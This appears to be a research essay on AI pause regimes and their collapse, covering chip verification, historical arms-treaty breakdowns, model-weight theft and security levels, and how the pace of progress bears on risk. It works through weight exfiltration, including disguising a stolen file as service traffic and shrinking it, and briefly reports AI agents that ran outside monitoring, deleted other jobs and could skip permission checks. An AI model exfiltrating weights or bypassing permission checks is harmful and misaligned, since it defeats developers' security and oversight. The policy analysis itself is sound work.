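*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) notes that states may accept an agreement only if they can tell whether the others are complying. The prospects for verifying chips are fairly good, because inspectors would have relatively few factories and large data centres to watch. Barnett thinks tracking new chips would be considerably easier than finding those already sold. If inspectors could not trust the monitoring devices, states could, as a last resort, switch off their chips and let rivals check that the chips had no power, but they would lose all the income from using them.

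Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the plan is expected to locate 98.5% of existing chips, partly through the customer records of Nvidia and TSMC. The remaining 1.5% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would be 300,000, or about half of what SpaceXAI had. The total sold will be larger by 2029, when Plan A would begin. A reader commenting on *additional research for plan a* cites a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, before allowing for the chance of detection. That is nearly as many as OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

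Rodriguez and Cox report the plan's claim that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open projects. This is plausible while the open projects keep growing, but once they pause, the covert project only needs enough time to catch up.

Secrecy also limits inspection. Barnett expects some states to refuse access to military data centres, which may hold large numbers of chips. Scher and colleagues concede that verifying their treaty could leak sensitive information. Gan's model includes only the resources that monitoring uses, not this risk, so governments might agree to less monitoring than the model allows.

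Algorithmic research is much harder to check than data centre construction. It needs no huge building or power supply, and its important results may be ideas that fit in a short document. Carlsmith thinks the United States could become confident that China was not building new data centres, but could hardly rule out a secret research programme using chips that had escaped monitoring. He adds that even if both governments wanted a mutual halt to such research, each might continue its own because it could not verify that the other had stopped.

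Hidden research would shorten the response window just as additional chips do, so inspectors could count every chip correctly and still overestimate the time they had. In Gan's model, research that made the follower's chips four times as effective would equal a year of compute growth and cut the initial window from 12 months to about 8.6. A fourfold gain takes about 15 months at the historical rate of algorithmic progress, though a secret programme would probably be slower.

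The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme shows how much a state can hide. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning such weapons, but Carlsmith notes that the convention had no effective means of verification and that the Soviets ran a huge weapons programme at many facilities for many years. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation as president of Russia. Accusations are also hard to settle without trusted inspections. Finke records that the United States and Russia still accuse each other of violating the convention. Gan's model assumes that every finding is public and true, but in practice a government might have to decide on disputed evidence whether to restart an AI race.

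The Soviet case is a closer match for secret research than for a complete AI breakout. A defector could develop better methods unnoticed, but it would probably still need many chips to turn them into a much more capable model, and inspectors are more likely to find the chips. Carlsmith therefore guesses that a large coalition relying mainly on control of compute could be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody was building AI capable of ending the world. He is much less hopeful about a pause lasting decades, because checking research closely enough to support one might require surveillance so extensive that he considers it dangerous in itself.

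## How restraint regimes have ended

A regime can also collapse without secret cheating, when a government openly leaves. The overhang objection's fourth premise requires such an exit to be too abrupt for a planned wind-down. Governments have withdrawn from several agreements that limited rivals' weapons, and in three of those cases it is fairly clear how much warning the other parties had and how fast everyone acted afterwards.

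### The nuclear test moratorium

On 31 October 1958, the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons on the understanding that the Soviet Union would do the same while diplomats negotiated a permanent ban. Nobody signed a treaty or sent inspectors. According to Sonicbomb, a website on nuclear testing, the United States declared itself free to test again at the end of 1959 but promised to give notice first. Days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, pledged not to test unless the West did. For its last 20 months, the moratorium therefore depended on two conditional promises. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

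Designers kept working, so untested ideas piled up. Time's *The Atom* describes specialists at the two American weapons laboratories reviewing old data and developing theories they could not check, while some of their colleagues moved to other fields. The U.S. State Department's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate*, a secret assessment from September 1961, lists what the Soviet military wanted to test: warheads for shooting down missiles, very large and very small bombs, and designs that needed less nuclear material.

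US intelligence thought the Soviet government had probably decided in late July 1961 to resume nuclear testing, as a crisis over Berlin added political reasons to the military ones. Crews had already spent many months preparing the test sites in case they were needed. Moscow announced its decision at the end of August, held the first test on 1 September, and had held 57 by the end of the year. The largest, on 30 October, released as much energy as 50 million tonnes of TNT, about 17 times as much as the largest Soviet test of 1958.

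The United States was less ready. It tested underground on 15 September, but did not test in the atmosphere again until late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union resumed atmospheric testing. According to an official history in the archive of ICAAD, a human rights group, President Kennedy had already been studying whether to resume, and first appealed personally to Khrushchev. The delay was partly deliberate. In a speech in Footage Farm's *Presidential Speech* (1962), Kennedy said his government had been determined not to rush into imitating the Soviet tests, although preparations had continued at full speed.

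President Kennedy could wait. The White House called the existing American weapons "wholly adequate", according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive. According to the full intelligence assessment, the U.S. State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961), new designs were very unlikely to become usable Soviet weapons within the next few months.

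The Soviet programme soon made up for most of the tests it had missed. At its 1958 rate of 36 a year, it would have held about 100 during the 34 months of the moratorium. In the 16 months after it resumed, it held 135, which is 87 more than the old rate would have produced. (The 1958 rate may be unusually high, since both sides had reason to finish tests before the moratorium began.)

In August 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except underground ones. Burr and Montford (2003) trace both the end of the moratorium and the shape of the treaty to pressure for testing on both sides. Kennedy had meanwhile decided never to repeat the moratorium. The Harvard Crimson's *The President's Speech* reports his argument that scientists cannot be expected to keep preparing tests that may never take place. In his January 1963 *Statement by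 the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*, Kennedy postponed underground tests during the negotiations, but kept the country ready to resume them and ruled out another indefinite moratorium.

An AI pause would raise the same problem of readiness. A government that lets its research teams disperse is vulnerable if its rival has kept a team together, but keeping a team ready to restart looks much like preparing for a breakout.

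The moratorium ended as abruptly as the fourth premise requires, yet Kennedy had months to decide how to respond. Other countries could detect an atmospheric explosion from far away, and a successful test was still a long way from a weapon in service. Rivals would have far less time if AI development resumed as suddenly, because a training run takes place inside a building and its developer can start using the model as soon as training ends.

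### The naval treaties

In Washington in 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships and largely stop building new ones for ten years. Japan could have three fifths as much battleship tonnage as Britain or the United States. A treaty signed in London in 1930 extended the building pause to the end of 1936 and limited smaller warships. As Finke explains, any member could end the Washington treaty for everyone after about 14 years by giving two years' notice, without stating a reason. Japan, which wanted equal tonnage, gave notice in December 1934.

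Aircraft, engines and guns kept improving while the naval treaties held. Navies also prepared within the rules. Japan, for example, built support ships that its shipyards could quickly convert into aircraft carriers. Finke notes that several members had broken the treaty, in spirit or outright, before Japan gave notice of withdrawal.

Britain began two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the limits expired, and three more later that year. The United States and Japan each began one that autumn. Japan's *Yamato* was nearly twice the old limit of 35,000 tons, and planners had started designing it around the time Japan gave notice. The US Congress voted to enlarge the navy by about 20% in 1938 and by another 70% in 1940. Even so, the first new British battleship entered service only in late 1940 and the first American one in 1941. *Yamato* followed in December 1941, seven years after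 Japan gave notice and days after it attacked Pearl Harbor.

Japan's turn towards expansion can explain both its withdrawal from the treaties and the war, so the war can't simply be blamed on the end of the treaties. Japan had already invaded Manchuria in 1931, three years before it gave notice of withdrawal. Finke counts the Washington treaty as a relative success.

The naval case is the slowest of the three. The other powers had two years' notice, and a battleship then took about four years to build. Shipyards were hard to hide, although Japan concealed the size of *Yamato*'s guns. A frontier data centre can be built in as little as four months, and a country leaving an AI treaty might not need to build one, because the chips would already be installed.

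### The Iran nuclear deal

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium in return for sanctions relief. But it kept many of its surplus centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in monitored storage, and its engineers kept their knowledge.

President Trump had campaigned against his predecessor's nuclear deal with Iran. In May 2018 he withdrew the United States from it and began restoring sanctions, although inspectors had found that Iran was keeping to its limits. Iran kept to them for another year. In July 2019 it exceeded the cap on its stockpile of enriched uranium, and it then raised enrichment in steps, to 20% in January 2021 and 60% that April. The table shows the most highly enriched part of the stockpile and breakout time estimates from those years.

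| Date | Enriched uranium | Estimated breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| 2013, before an interim deal | about 200 kg at 20% | two to three months |
| 2016 to 2018, under the deal | at most 300 kg at 3.67% | about 12 months |
| Early 2023 | nearly 90 kg at 60% | about 12 days |
| June 2025 | about 440 kg at 60% | less than a week |

Iran's uranium stockpile in June 2025 would have been enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. Israel attacked many of Iran's nuclear facilities that month, and Scher and colleagues recount that American airstrikes followed nine days later.

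The Iran nuclear deal restricted only Iran's nuclear program, and the United States withdrew from it. If an AI treaty between the United States and China collapsed, both countries could resume the work it had restricted, and neither would be as easy to attack as Iran. Iran also moved slowly, at least partly to gain bargaining power over sanctions. It first breached the deal almost 14 months after the American withdrawal, and its breakout time took more than four years to fall from 12 months to 12 days. During much of that time, inspectors could still weigh Iran's uranium, but inspectors for an AI treaty would have no comparable way to measure what a country's researchers had learned.

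The recovery of Iran's nuclear program shows that a cap offers little protection after it lapses if the equipment and expertise survive. By 2023, Iran was much closer to a bomb than before the nuclear deal.

### Do temporary restrictions usually persist?

In the AI Impacts study described earlier, Jeffrey Heninger doubts that governments would lift an AI ban completely. He cites the regulatory ratchet, the tendency of rules to accumulate because legislators and agencies have more reason to pass them than to repeal them. The coalition that won a temporary ban still exists when the ban is due to expire, and by then the ban is the status quo. The industry that opposes it has probably lost money and influence. Heninger makes an exception for rules whose results are so visibly bad that they provoke an even stronger reaction. When governments or scientific bodies end a ban, they often keep milder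 rules, as happened after the 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research.

These arguments fit domestic regulation better than agreements between rivals. Repealing a law usually takes a majority in a legislature, but Khrushchev and Trump could each end their country's participation without one.

Five of the eight international agreements in Finke's survey are still in force: the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, biological weapons, climate change and the ozone layer. The three that have ended are the Washington naval treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (which the United States left in 2002) and START, a US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons whose last successor has now expired. All three limited direct military competition among a few great powers, as a US–China agreement on AI would. Eight selected cases can't establish a general rule,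 and some of the surviving treaties require little of the strongest states. For example, no country with nuclear weapons has signed the prohibition treaty.

Milder rules did follow in two of the three precedents above. The partial test ban came in 1963, but only after the largest test series in history. In 1936 Britain, the United States and France agreed to keep limiting the size of warships, but not their total number. Japan refused to join, and the others soon raised the limits. Heninger may therefore be right that restrictions rarely disappear for good, but the overhang objection is correct that the period before new ones take hold is dangerous.

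The arms-control pattern seems the better guide for an international AI regime. The ratchet might still help if the United States had written its limits into domestic law, because those limits could outlast the treaty. But a government that left the treaty in order to race would presumably try to repeal them too.

### The exit articles of MIRI's draft

Plan S is based on a treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues at MIRI. The treaty has no end date, but Article XV lets a member withdraw with 12 months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. Many arms treaties use this wording, which leaves the judgement to the departing state. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* requires six months' notice and a statement of the events. Finke suggests four months, which is shorter than most of the notice periods in a study of 86 agreements.

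The article also requires the departing state to help inspectors certify, during the 12 months, that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. The state must transfer all its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment to approved control outside its territory, or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues say these terms go beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties.

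If a state gave up its chips when it left the regime, its exit would release little overhang, because it would keep its researchers and their knowledge but not the hardware. But a government would most likely leave because it wanted to develop AI, so it would have a strong reason to keep the chips.

The draft deals with this in Article XII, which lets members take "Protective Actions" against any state, including one that has left, if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. They should normally try sanctions and other pressure first, but they may go on to sabotage, seizure or military strikes. Scher and colleagues cite precedents including Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly built by the United States and Israel that destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges. They also acknowledge the failure to stop North Korea, which left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty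 and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

Article XII would be least convincing against the United States or China. Both have nuclear weapons, and the United States has most of the world's advanced AI chips, so Article XV would require it to give up or destroy an enormous industry. Either country's departure would also do more damage than any other's. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of the draft, such as switches that let each country permanently disable the other's chips, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. States would have to install these while they were still cooperating.

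The draft also allows the regime to end without any withdrawal. Under Article XIV, amendments take effect once every member of the Executive Council agrees, and the council would initially consist of the United States and China. Scher and colleagues present this requirement as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the limits, but it protects the limits only as long as one of the two governments objects. If both wanted to resume, they could raise the limits without a vote by the regime's other members or a 12-month wait.

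Leaving out an exit clause would not make a regime permanent. Finke cites the general law of treaties, which in narrow cases allows a state to leave because circumstances have fundamentally changed.

Notice periods prevent one country from gaining a surprise lead, but they also mean every member knows when to be ready. If others decided to follow the departing state, as Scher and colleagues fear, several countries could prepare during the same 12 months and restart at about the same time.

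### What could end an AI regime

A change of government is the best-documented trigger. Besides leaving the Iran deal, the United States has left the Paris climate agreement, rejoined it and given notice again as the presidency passed between parties. Plan A's pause from 2035 to 2040 would include at least one US presidential election, and a 20-year halt would include five. If, for illustration, each election had an independent 15% chance of producing a president who left the regime, the chance of it surviving all five would be 0.85^5, or about 44%. The possibility of a change of leadership or policy in Beijing would lower this further.

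The risk may change over time. If the ratchet works, the risk should fall as people get used to the limits, but in Gan's model restraint becomes harder to sustain as chips accumulate.

Dates written into a treaty can also lead to its collapse. Finke warns that if an agreement expires after a fixed period, its opponents know when to concentrate their lobbying. The United States and Russia extended New START, the last of the START treaties, only two days before it was due to lapse. MIRI's draft avoids this by having no end date, though there would be a review conference every three years.

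A visible foreign advance would give even a cautious government a reason to leave. Finke's withdrawal clause covers one such case, in which a country outside the treaty catches up. A suspected advance might be enough. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders could have to weigh the risk of a covert project succeeding against the risk of cancelling the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Since AI research is hard to observe, they might decide based on rumours. But the Soviet decision to resume nuclear testing in 1961 shows that a government may leave without a foreign advance. According to US intelligence, Moscow went ahead even though the United States did not appear to have decided to resume its own tests.

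The three precedents are a poor guide to commercial pressure, because governments were the only customers for nuclear tests and battleships. AI companies sell to the whole economy. Finke expects companies to work hard to satisfy whatever condition would lift the limits, whether or not the danger had fallen. Companies confident that an agreement would lapse could use its last months to prepare for larger projects, so the overhang might grow fastest just before the end.

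The strength of this pressure would depend on the regime. Heninger's argument assumes that a ban weakens the industry it restricts, which could well happen under Plan S. Under Plan A, dozens of companies would keep selling expert-level AI during the pause, and they would have the money to lobby for a restart and the data centres to take advantage of one.

Public fear could counter that pressure, but the fear may not last. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. If a serious AI accident created that will and the treaty then prevented further accidents for years, voters could begin to wonder why they were still making sacrifices for the halt.

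## Theft or leak of the single project's model weights

A regime can lose control of frontier AI even if every government keeps its promises. If a spy copies the leading project's model weights, or an employee publishes them, other actors can reach the frontier without training anything. The limits on that model would then end within days, as abruptly as the overhang objection's fourth premise assumes, although the limits on training its successor might survive.

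### What a thief gets

RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation, lists only two things that someone with stolen weights still needs: chips to run the model and the model's architecture (the layout of its network), which the thief may be able to work out from the file. The thief can then remove the safeguards, train the model further for a new purpose, or use it for AI research, and the developer can't monitor any of this. RAND put the computing cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words), so a billion tokens, or roughly 750 million words, would cost less than $5,000.

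Stolen model weights do not come with chips, training data, training software or the people who know how to build the next version. In a race, a stolen model therefore loses much of its value within months as the leading developers build better ones. But if development is paused for five years, a model stolen in the first year could still match the frontier in the fifth, and attackers would have all five years to steal it.

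Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that stolen weights are useful at once, whereas a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to make it more helpful. A spy who learned of it before publication would not have gained a working model, but could have improved any language model they were able to train. A thief without enough chips, data and engineers to train a model could do little with such a secret except sell it.

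Methods are also harder to guard. A company can keep its weights on a few secured servers, but a method exists in code, documents and researchers' heads, and an overheard phone call may be enough to give away an important one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts who thought that attackers at every level of skill could exploit human sources. The two kinds of theft overlap because weights can reveal some of the methods behind them.

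Distillation imitates a model using only its answers, not its weights. In September 2026, US security agencies accused six China-based companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). ChinaTalk reports that one campaign, by Alibaba, involved 151 million exchanges. The imitation is usually weaker than the original, and a regime could prevent distillation by closing public access to the best models.

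Closing that access could make theft more tempting. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's own document, reports Anthropic's view that stealing weights becomes relatively more attractive as developers block other ways of extracting a model's abilities. A consolidation regime would block nearly all of them, including building a comparable model.

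### Why limits on outgoing data matter

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights, and each takes up one byte. The file is then 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits, and

copying time = file size in bits / connection speed in bits per second

Copying 1 terabyte of weights takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit a second and about 93 days at 1 megabit a second. The slower rate would give a security team three months to notice the theft. This is why Anthropic included limits on outgoing data in the protections it introduced in May 2025, along with a rule that two people must authorise certain sensitive actions.

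The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would fail and severely harm legitimate use. The limits are difficult partly because a popular AI service has to send out a lot of data anyway. If its customers receive a million tokens a second at about four bytes each, the legitimate traffic is 32 megabits a second, enough to carry the whole file in under three days. A thief who could disguise only 1% of that traffic would need about 290 days. The thief could also shrink the file by storing each parameter less precisely, which would make the model somewhat worse, or avoid the network by carrying out a hard drive.

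Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. It is meant to detect tampering, but such a check might also expose a file disguised as model outputs. A project with no outside customers could guard against this more easily by allowing much less data out.

### How well developers guard their weights

RAND based its framework on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. The framework defines five security levels (SLs) by which attackers a system could probably stop.

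| Level | Attackers the system could probably stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

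RAND's top two security levels, SL4 and SL5, differ mainly in how much priority an attacking state gives to stealing the weights. RAND assumes that a leading state can carry out more than a hundred standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones. If a single project had the world's best AI, rival governments would presumably make stealing its weights a top priority, so the project would need SL5.

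In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time. It thought the necessary measures might take five years to develop and would probably need help from national security agencies. Except when the model is serving users, its weights would have to stay on a network with no connection to the outside world. Some experts believed that the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others said nothing could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

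Developers were well short of SL5 in 2025 and 2026. Anthropic designed its May 2025 protections to stop attackers other than states. In her talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were moving from SL2 to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4, though she noted that companies don't publish this information. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. It credits Anthropic with some progress towards SL4, such as letting only approved software run. It also notes that Anthropic limits outgoing data through the network, while SL4 requires those limits to be enforced in hardware.

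According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company still left highly capable state attackers and sophisticated insiders outside the scope of its protections. Anthropic said no frontier developer, itself included, could protect its weights against such attackers. The public version lists ten controls and withholds caveats about six, without identifying which.

Anthropic's plans have changed too. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes an earlier policy that promised protection against theft by states by the time AI was dramatically speeding up AI progress. Anthropic was the only company to say it wanted this, and the essay expresses doubt that it was on track. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the 2026 version recommends SL4 for the industry and says developers should guard against insiders up to and including the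 chief executive. SL4 is one level below what a single world-leading project would need.

Anthropic's published roadmap shows how tight the timing is. In May 2026 the company was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes of isolated working environments, mostly to learn how much they would reduce productivity, and planned to run some models in isolation soon. It aims to complete most of a long list of other security improvements by July 2027. But it also considers it plausible that AI could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, several months before that deadline.

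A regime that froze development would give security teams time to catch up. A five-year pause is about as long as RAND thought the SL5 measures might take. *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that the SL5 Task Force is already trying to turn SL5 into a standard companies can adopt. The danger would be greatest early in the regime, when the project had just gathered the best models and still relied on the security of the companies that built them.

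Secrecy can also conflict with the rest of the regime. Barnett and Scher describe a scenario where states deter each other from racing by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. This requires security strong enough to keep models away from terrorists and criminals but weak enough for rival states to monitor the projects and interfere. A regime with inspections faces a milder version of this conflict, because inspectors from rival countries need some access to the places where the weights are stored.

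### Leaks and near misses

The best-known leak is of LLaMA, a language model that Meta shared with approved researchers in early 2023. By March, somebody had put the weights online for anyone to download. RAND counts LLaMA as one of the most capable models of its time to leak irreversibly, and says there is arguably a second, citing a January 2024 case in which the head of the French company Mistral confirmed the leak of a model that reportedly came close to GPT-4. Neither case is good evidence of how hard it is to steal closely guarded weights, since LLaMA, at least, had already been shared with many outsiders.

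There appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier company's closely held weights since then, but that is only weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most such intruders remain inside a system for years before anyone discovers them.

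Companies have disclosed security failures less serious than the theft of weights. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and learned private details of its technology. In early 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a digital key that let them use Mythos Preview, a model it had released only to selected organisations. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the model was reachable for about two weeks and nobody accessed the weights. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, which it could not have done if the contractors had copied the weights.

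Another incident in the same account shows how a company could miss a theft. An Anthropic employee had set AI agents to work on a computing cluster with highly sensitive resources, outside the company's automated monitoring. Anthropic found out only because one of the agents deleted many other jobs, whereas a thief could copy a file without disrupting anything. Anthropic has since added controls that it thinks would very probably have stopped the agents from skipping permission checks, but it still doesn't monitor all use of its sensitive clusters.

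### One project or five

Consolidation leaves thieves with fewer targets. Suppose there are five frontier projects, each with an independent 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. The chance that thieves rob at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.10)^5 ≈ 41%

A single project with the same security would have a 10% chance, and one twice as well guarded would have 5%. The table extends this to a five-year regime.

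| | Chance of at least one theft in a year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Five projects at 10% a year each | 41% | 93% |
| One project at 10% a year | 10% | 41% |
| One project at 5% a year | 5% | 23% |

Stealing from the single project might do more harm, because its model could be far ahead of anything else the thief could get. With five projects, the stolen model might not be the best, and several competitors would already have something similar. On the one-year figures, theft from the better-guarded single project would have to be about eight times as harmful to cancel out its lower probability. Whether it would be that harmful depends mostly on how far ahead the project is.

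The five projects share suppliers and software, so assuming that thefts are independent probably overstates the combined risk, as it does for critical attempts. If a theft from one project always meant a theft from all five, the yearly chance of at least one theft would be 10%, the same as for one project with ordinary security.

The chance of theft also depends on the attackers, which the comparison ignores. Spies who now divide their attention among five companies would concentrate on one project, and governments that the regime barred from building their own frontier models would want the project's weights more. The project might therefore need much better security just to stay at 10%. If it took over the staff and data centres of all five companies, it would also have more people and sites to watch. RAND's experts agreed that insiders are a significant risk, but disagreed about whether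 to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer.

A state that steals the weights has to guard its own copy, and may do so less well than the project did, so one theft could lead to others. On the other hand, a single project would find it easier to justify the cost and inconvenience of SL5 than five companies competing for customers would. On these numbers, consolidation is the better option if it brings much better security, but it may not do so from the first day.

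### How many copies a thief could run

The number of copies a thief can run depends first on memory. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the trillion-parameter model above would fill 12.5 of them. In practice a thief would probably use 16, which leaves about 280 gigabytes for working memory. Several tasks can share one loaded set of weights. If each long task needs 14 gigabytes of working memory, 16 chips can handle 20 tasks at once, as if 20 copies of the model were running.

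The chips would also be fast enough. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so twenty tasks running at 25 tokens a second each would take 10^15 operations a second, an eighth of what 16 H100s perform in training. Each task would produce about 19 words a second, several times faster than most people read.

| H100s, or their equivalent | Sets of weights loaded | Tasks at once |
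|---|---|---|
| 16 (the most Plan S leaves unmonitored) | 1 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 62 | about 1,200 |
| 300,000 (those Plan A might fail to locate) | 18,750 | 375,000 |
| 1 million (roughly China's share at the end of 2025) | 62,500 | 1.25 million |

These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, which makes them faster, but a very long task may need far more working memory than assumed here. The figures also depend on the thief using every chip to run the model, leaving none for training or experiments.

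A criminal group with a rack of chips worth half a million dollars could run a small team of AI workers. That could be very dangerous if the model was able to attack computer networks or make biological weapons, but the group would still be far from building a better model. A state could run hundreds of thousands of copies. If the stolen model matched human experts, as it would during Plan A's pause, the state would suddenly have a research workforce larger than any company's human staff.

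Adding workers doesn't speed up research in proportion, because their experiments also need chips. The earlier calculation for a three-year pause assumed that every lab started at the frozen frontier, and a theft would put a small lab there. Even from that starting point, a lab with a hundredth of the largest lab's chips would need between 21 months and six years to make 18 months' worth of normal progress, depending on how fast chips had accumulated. The accumulated stock of chips therefore largely determines how quickly a stolen model could lead to a critical attempt.

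### Whether a leak ends the regime

A leak does the most damage to a regime meant to keep frontier AI in one place. In Barnett and Scher's US National Project, keeping advanced AI away from terrorists is one of the government's main tasks, and a public leak would mean the government had failed at it. A leak would do less damage to a halt based on controlling chips. Under Plan S, anyone could run a leaked model on 16 unmonitored H100s, but training a more capable one would still require facilities that inspectors watch. There may also be less to steal under a halt, because most leading Chinese companies already publish their weights.

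Plan A falls between the two. Its research is public and dozens of companies are at the frontier, so a thief would gain little over them. But the companies have dozens of sets of expert-level weights to guard, and they can't easily cut their models off from the internet because they serve customers. RAND said in 2024 that nobody could protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers. A covert project that had fallen behind the open ones could catch up in one step by stealing a set of weights.

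Secret theft by a rival state may be more destabilising than a public leak. In Gan's model, the leader would have 12 months to respond to a breakout at the start of the pause, but it loses that time if the follower steals its weights. The two countries then become equal rivals, and their agreement is harder to sustain. Inspectors watching data centres might see nothing unusual, because the theft requires no new chips or training.

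Stealing the weights would let the thief catch up once, but it would not remove whatever had put the leader ahead. A leader with many times the compute would normally regain its lead, but only by resuming development. A government that discovered a theft would therefore have a reason to break its own pause, and it might do so on suspicion alone if it could not tell whether the weights had been taken. Breaking the pause would end the regime, which the theft itself would only have damaged.

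The developer cannot recall stolen weights, and a public leak leaves too many copies to find. It can fix the security flaw the thief used and keep the next model in a more isolated system. It can also use its own copy of the model to find and repair weaknesses in important software before the thief exploits them. Anthropic did something similar when it set up Project Glasswing to help secure critical software before the wider release of its Mythos 5 model.

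Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that policy should treat the unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, but a developer can't report a theft it hasn't discovered. If the developer quickly discovers that a state has stolen the weights, other governments may still be able to restrict that state's access to chips and take the other emergency measures available after a collapse. The thief has a reason to keep the weights from spreading, since a copy is worth less to it once everyone has one. A secret theft might therefore give the regime one new rival, whereas a public leak would give the model to everyone with enough chips to run it.

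## Whether a sudden jump is worse than gradual progress

After a collapse, AI might leap only to the level it would have reached anyway. The objection's last premise is that reaching that level suddenly is more dangerous than reaching it gradually. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts asks how much better it is to have two years' worth of progress over two years than to have none for two years and then all of it at once. Both routes reach the same capability on the same date and differ only in pace. A pause followed by a slow restart is a different case because it would reach that level years later.

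### Danger from using a system and from building the next one

Whether a sudden jump is worse than gradual progress depends on how much of the danger is state hazard and how much is step hazard. State hazard is the risk that builds up each month a system of a given capability is in use. A deployed model may act against its developers' intentions, and longer use gives it more chances to do so. Step hazard is the risk added by each gain in capability, because developers have to train a stronger system before anyone knows its properties.

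Gan, who takes the distinction from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, combines the two in one formula:

hazard per month = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed] × e^(−*S*)

*F* is the capability of the best system, and speed is how much capability developers gain in a month. *h*(*F*) is the state hazard of using a system at level *F*. *k*(*F*) is the step hazard of each unit of progress at that level, so the step hazard per month is *k*(*F*) times speed. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of about 0.69 in *S* halves both hazards. During a pause the speed is zero, so only state hazard remains.

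Monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%.

### Whether speed adds to the danger

Suppose one developer makes two years of progress at a steady pace, with a step hazard of 0.005 a month, which adds up to 0.12. A second developer waits 18 months and then makes the same progress in six, at four times the speed. The table shows the second developer's total under three assumptions about how step hazard responds to speed.

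| Step hazard rises with | Hazard per month at four times the speed | Total over six months | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| the square root of speed | 0.01 | 0.06 | 6% |
| speed | 0.02 | 0.12 | 11% |
| the square of speed | 0.08 | 0.48 | 38% |

If step hazard is proportional to speed, a developer moving four times as fast faces four times the monthly danger for a quarter of the time, so the total is the same. If the hazard rises with the square of speed, the monthly danger is 16 times as high and the total is four times as high. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, derive the general rule for technology of any kind. If the hazard rises with speed to some power, going faster lowers the total when the power is below 1, leaves it unchanged at 1 and raises it above 1. Gan cites the 2026 version of their paper for this point. 2PM's *Strategy*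 (2026) quotes the revised paper's condition for higher risk, which is a hazard "strictly convex in the rate of experimentation".

Nobody has measured this power for AI. It would be 1 if the risk from each new system did not depend on what else was under development at the time. It would probably be higher if speed made developers skip tests. Suppose a team needs a month to test a model, and a tested model carries a 0.1% risk of disaster while an untested one carries 1%. If the developer builds one model a month, the team can test them all, and four models carry a total risk of about 0.4%. If the developer builds four a month, the team can test only one, and the total is about 3.1%, nearly eight times as high. The chips that piled up during a pause could also run tests, so testing might partly keep up. But some testing means watching how people use a system over weeks or months, and more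 chips would not shorten that.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also find that good policy can make faster progress safer even when the power is somewhat above 1, because a planner who sees risks arriving faster spends more on preventing them. This assumes the planner chooses the best available policy, which seems unlikely just after a treaty breaks down.

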